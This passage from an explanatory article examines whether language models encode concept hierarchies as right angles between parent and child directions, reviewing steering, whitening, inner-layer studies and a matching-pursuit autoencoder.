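One passage ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Steering towards third-person verbs should move probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Dual steering did this, while Euclidean steering gave much of the probability to "to" partway through. In MetaCLIP-2, Euclidean steering from cat to dog temporarily made a picture with both animals the top result.

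The advantage was not uniform, since Euclidean steering also kept side effects low for several concepts when the added vector was the average difference between context embeddings for the two sides of the contrast. The probes also did not fully meet the theorem's conditions, because the probability of the concept varied among embeddings with the same probe score.

The lay summary of *The Information Geometry of Softmax* attributes unstable steering to the "mistaken geometric assumption" that the space is flat and Euclidean. But the experiments compared dual steering with adding a probe's vector directly, without the whitening-based conversion from 2023. We therefore don't know how much of dual steering's gain comes from using a covariance matrix at all and how much from updating it for each text.

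### What happens to the right angle between parent and child

Park, Nief and colleagues do not apply the new geometry to parents and children, but the calculation with nested lists extends to it because the tokens can have unequal weights. If we measure angles with the covariance for a particular text, the probability that the next token is on a list replaces that list's share of the vocabulary.

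Let p be the probability of an animal word, and suppose that mammals account for half of it. If the concept vectors are exact and their lengths are set by the same rule as before, the cosine in statement (a) is −p/(2 − p).

| Weights on the tokens | Probability of an animal word | Cosine in (a) | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal, with 1,000 animal tokens among 256,000 | 0.4% | −0.002 | 90.1° |
| a text after which half the probability is on animals | 50% | −0.33 | 109° |
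| a text after which nearly all the probability is on animals | 90% | −0.82 | 145° |

The parent and child directions are at right angles only when animal words are rare. The right angle disappears where the choice among animals matters most, such as after "At the zoo we saw a". The claim that hierarchy appears as right angles therefore has to specify that every word in the vocabulary is weighted equally. Measuring angles by the directions' effect on predictions would give a different answer for each text.

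The functional part of the theory does not depend on how we measure angles, because adding an exact "animal" vector preserves the odds between "dog" and "owl" after every text.

Even an intervention that preserves the odds between two words can make both less likely. Park, Nief and colleagues criticise their group's earlier papers for testing interventions by changes in log odds, and the paper on hierarchies also tested them this way. Suppose that "dog" and "owl" each have a probability of 40% and "the" has 20%. If an imperfect "animal" vector doubles the weight of both animals but multiplies the weight of "the" by ten, the odds between "dog" and "owl" don't change, yet each drops to 22%. Tests of the log odds between animals would not reveal this drop.

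The fixed inner product remains in use. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from it. Park's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), combines the causal inner product, dual steering and the paper on hierarchies into what its abstract calls a unified framework. The abstract restates that hierarchical relations are encoded through orthogonality, but it doesn't mention a new test of that result or how a fixed right angle fits with a geometry that varies from text to text.

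## Is the pattern found inside models, before the output layer?

Park and colleagues' theorem and WordNet tests cover only the last step of a language model, where the model compares the context embedding with the unembedding vectors. Before that step, the text passes through a series of layers, 18 in Gemma-2B. Each layer adds to a running vector, called an activation, for every token. Sparse autoencoders and most steering methods work on activations, so it matters whether the right angles exist there too.

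The theory does not carry over directly to activations inside the model. At the output layer, adding a given vector to the context embedding changes the log odds of two tokens by the same amount after every text. An earlier activation still has to pass through the remaining layers, which are nonlinear, so adding the same vector there can have different effects in different texts.

Whitening has no obvious counterpart inside the model either, because it relies on the unembedding matrix, which holds one fixed vector per token. In a middle layer, "dog" has a different vector in every sentence, so there is no natural list of vectors to weight equally. Park and colleagues call the geometry of the internal layers an important open question.

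### Reading out a category is easier than finding a right angle

Most studies of inner layers test whether a linear readout can recover a category, for example whether the dot product with some vector separates animals from everything else. This is weaker than hierarchical orthogonality. In the earlier model with three words and two dimensions, the vector (1, 0) perfectly separates animals from other words and (0, 1) does the same for mammals, yet the angle between the animal vector and the step from it to the mammal vector is 135 degrees.

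Multiplying all activations by an invertible matrix can change the angles between them, but a readout still gives the same values if we adjust its vector to match. Researchers can therefore test readouts in any layer without choosing an inner product, but they need to choose one to determine whether two directions are orthogonal.

An exact readout implies a near-right angle after whitening. The earlier calculation with nested word lists works for any collection of vectors whitened over that same collection. If 10% of the words in a sample are animals, 3% are mammals, and both have exact concept vectors, the angle in statement (a) is about 93 degrees. An exact readout must give every animal the same score and every other word zero, and the studies of inner layers test much looser readouts.

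### The middle layers of Gemma and LLaMA

Nava and Wyart examined the middle layer of two models, layer 9 of Gemma-2B and layer 8 of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They gave each model a single capitalised word, such as "Animal" or "Cat", with no sentence around it, and recorded the activation at the word's last token. They centred the activations but did not whiten them. They then repeated their eigenvector comparison on small WordNet trees, which tests whether the similarity between concepts falls with distance in the tree.

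The activations matched the theory better than either shuffled baseline, but the match was much weaker than for the unembedding vectors. The lack of whitening probably doesn't explain the difference, because Gemma's unembedding vectors still matched well when Nava and Wyart only centred them. The one-word prompts and the choice of layer may have contributed, since Nava and Wyart deliberately did not tune either.

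This is evidence that related concepts have related activations, not that parent and step are perpendicular. Nava and Wyart did not compute the parent-child cosine for activations. Extracting the activations took them about 30 minutes on an Apple M4 processor, so computing the cosine too would have taken little extra compute.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* comes closer to a direct test, because its average cosine of about zero for (a) covers several layers. But as noted earlier, shared members alone could produce that average. An informative test inside a model would need the same controls as at the output layer, especially a comparison with random subsets of the parent's words.

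### Linear maps from child to parent

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurements of hierarchy in inner layers, in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They studied two models from Meta's LLaMA family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their hierarchies cover places, research topics, people, organisations and organisms, and unlike the WordNet lists, include names that take several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth".

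For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, Sakata and colleagues estimated a linear map from a child's activation in an earlier layer to its parent's activation in a later one. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the map takes the activation for "Osaka" in layer 12 to the activation for "Japan" in layer 21. They estimated each map by measuring how small changes in the child's activation change the parent's, and averaging over eight examples. Running the map backwards turns the activation for "Japan" into a vector that should point towards the activations of things in Japan. They scaled each of these vectors to length 1.

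They scored the vectors in two ways. Accuracy is the share of children for which the correct parent's vector has the largest dot product with the child's activation. Causality is the share of cases in which editing the activations changes the model's answer. For "Paris is part of", they subtracted the vector for France from the activation of "Paris" in every layer and added the vector for Germany. The edit succeeded if "Germany" became more likely than "France".

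They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others, such as fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa. They also excluded cases in which the model did not already know the child's parent. The table compares the learned maps in Llama 3.1 8B with a simpler method that averages the activations of a parent's children.

| Domain | Accuracy, learned maps | Accuracy, averages | Causality, learned maps | Causality, averages |
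|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 41% | 67% | 42% |
| Research topics | 52% | 29% | 35% | 5% |
| People | 89% | 47% | 65% | 10% |
| Organisations | 93% | 35% | 57% | 7% |
| Organisms | 72% | 44% | 57% | 18% |

Averaging activations corresponds to the mean estimate at the output layer, where Park and colleagues preferred the LDA estimate. Inside Llama 3.1 8B, the averages do much worse than the learned maps. Some of the gap may come from the choice of inner product, since centring and whitening affect the direction an average gives. Still, anyone who uses averaged activations to test (a) inside a model should first check that the averages point in directions the model uses.

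A model may not use a category in the form in which it can be read out. The clearest case is Qwen3 14B. Among the organisms that all four models knew, the maps found the right parent 80% of the time, but the edits changed the model's answer only 12% of the time.

Sakata and colleagues also varied the rank of the backward map, which is the number of independent directions it can use. Scores peaked at a rank of roughly 150 to 250, in models whose activations have 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. Maps fitted on one domain often found the right parents in another, but edits made with them usually failed. The directions behind the edits also overlapped less between domains than within them. Low overlap is expected by chance in large spaces, since two random 160-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would score only about 4% on the researchers' measure.

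They conclude that the domains nevertheless share a similar structure, because the clouds of parent vectors have similar shapes. On a measure of how different two shapes are, pairs of hierarchical domains averaged 1.88, while pairs of a hierarchical domain and a collection of ordinary nouns averaged 4.87. However, the parent vectors had passed through the learned maps and the nouns' activations had not, so the maps could have created some of the similarity.

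None of these measurements tests whether parent and child directions are orthogonal. Statement (a) depends on the lengths of the concept vectors, and Sakata and colleagues set every length to 1. Their edits come closer to testing the functional definition, which concerns what a vector may and may not change. One successful edit changed the model's location for the Indian city of Silvassa from India to Japan. Under an exact hierarchy, the model should still place the city in Asia, but the success criterion compares only India with Japan.

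Whitening these activations and measuring the angles would not be enough, because the organism hierarchy has only 555 entries, far fewer than the models have dimensions. Whitening so few vectors makes every pair equally similar, as in the example with six letters, and any made-up hierarchy then satisfies (a). Testing the maps on unseen branches protects the readout results from a similar problem, but a cosine test would need many more words than dimensions.

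### Concept vectors that move with the text

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, study how context changes a concept's activation. Their work bears only indirectly on how parent and child concepts relate, but it calls into question whether an inner layer has a single "animal" vector to test.

The experiment used about 1,000 words and 23 models from six families. Each word appeared in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that stressed aspects such as its category or the feelings it evokes. A word's displacement is its activation in one of the other five prompts minus its activation in the neutral one. The leading direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in displacements. It would have accounted for nearly all of it if each prompt had moved all words in the same way.

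Our earlier example shows why this matters for (a). Let animal be (2, 0, 0) and mammal be (2, 1, 0), so the step between them is perpendicular to animal. If a context adds (0, 1, 0) to every word, the step stays the same but the animal vector becomes (2, 1, 0), and the angle between the step and the animal vector falls to 63 degrees. Centring the vectors again restores the right angle. If the context instead moves only the words for mammals, by (−1, 0, 0), the step becomes (−1, 1, 0) and the angle is 135 degrees. Centring hardly helps in this case, because words for mammals are a small part of the vocabulary.

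Context may also affect parents and children differently. Hu and colleagues found that concrete words move in more uniform directions than abstract ones, with rank correlations between −0.21 and −0.41 in the four models they tabulate. General concepts such as "organism" tend to be more abstract than specific ones such as "dog", so their vectors may be less stable from text to text. The correlations are modest, but a test inside a model should still cover many contexts, because a single prompt could give a right angle, or miss one, by accident.

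### An autoencoder that assumes right angles

*From Flat to Hierarchical* assumes that directions on different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, while those on the same level may overlap, and calls this conditional orthogonality. The assumption comes close to the theorem only if the directions are steps such as "mammal minus animal". Even then it goes beyond the theorem, because it requires "mammal minus animal" to be perpendicular to "oak minus tree", and none of the four statements covers such a pair.

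The paper also credits Park and colleagues with showing that cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective, tends to encourage orthogonal structure for hierarchies. But Park and colleagues did not study training. They write that they seek only to understand the structure of linear representations, if these exist, and not to justify their existence.

The proposed autoencoder uses matching pursuit, an older method for describing a signal with a few entries from a large dictionary:

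1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Find the dictionary entry with the largest dot product with the remainder.
3. Subtract that entry, multiplied by the dot product, from the remainder.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

If r is the remainder and D is the chosen entry, scaled to length 1, the new remainder is r − (D · r)D. Its dot product with D is D · r − D · r = 0. The new remainder is perpendicular to D for any input, including noise, so this is not evidence about the model. The subtraction guarantees a right angle only with the entry chosen last, but the researchers observed that remainders are often nearly perpendicular to all earlier entries too. Training the dictionary could produce this even if the activations contain no hierarchy.

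The researchers tested their autoencoder on an artificial tree of concepts whose levels are perpendicular by design, varying how similar the concepts within a level were. It recovered the structure both within and between levels. Existing sparse autoencoders, including one trained with a hierarchical objective, did not. This is good evidence that the method works when levels are perpendicular, but the test doesn't show whether they are perpendicular in a trained network.

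In the image model DINOv2 and in CLIP, which matches images with captions, the method also found features that ordinary encoders miss. This may not be because parent and child directions are at right angles. An encoder that chooses entries one at a time is more flexible than one that makes a single linear pass, so it could do better even on activations with no hierarchy.

The method does not need the entries to be exactly at right angles. Suppose the dictionary contains only two entries, "animal" and "mammal minus animal", with cosine c between them, and an activation is twice the first plus the second. Matching pursuit picks "animal" first and then "mammal minus animal". The table gives the amount it assigns to each and the length of what remains.

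| Cosine between the entries | Amount of "animal" (true value 2) | Amount of the step (true value 1) | Length of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

Each further step multiplies the remainder by c, so small departures from a right angle cause little error. A dictionary that stores whole concept vectors causes a different problem. If it has one entry in the direction of "mammal" and another in the direction of "animal", an activation equal to the mammal vector matches the "mammal" entry perfectly. After the encoder subtracts that match, nothing remains, so "animal" never appears in the description.

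Approximate orthogonality would be enough, but it has to hold between the steps and in the space where the autoencoder works. Matching pursuit takes ordinary dot products between activations, whereas Park and colleagues reported cosines near zero for whitened unembedding vectors. Without whitening, the cosines in Gemma-2B moved away from zero.
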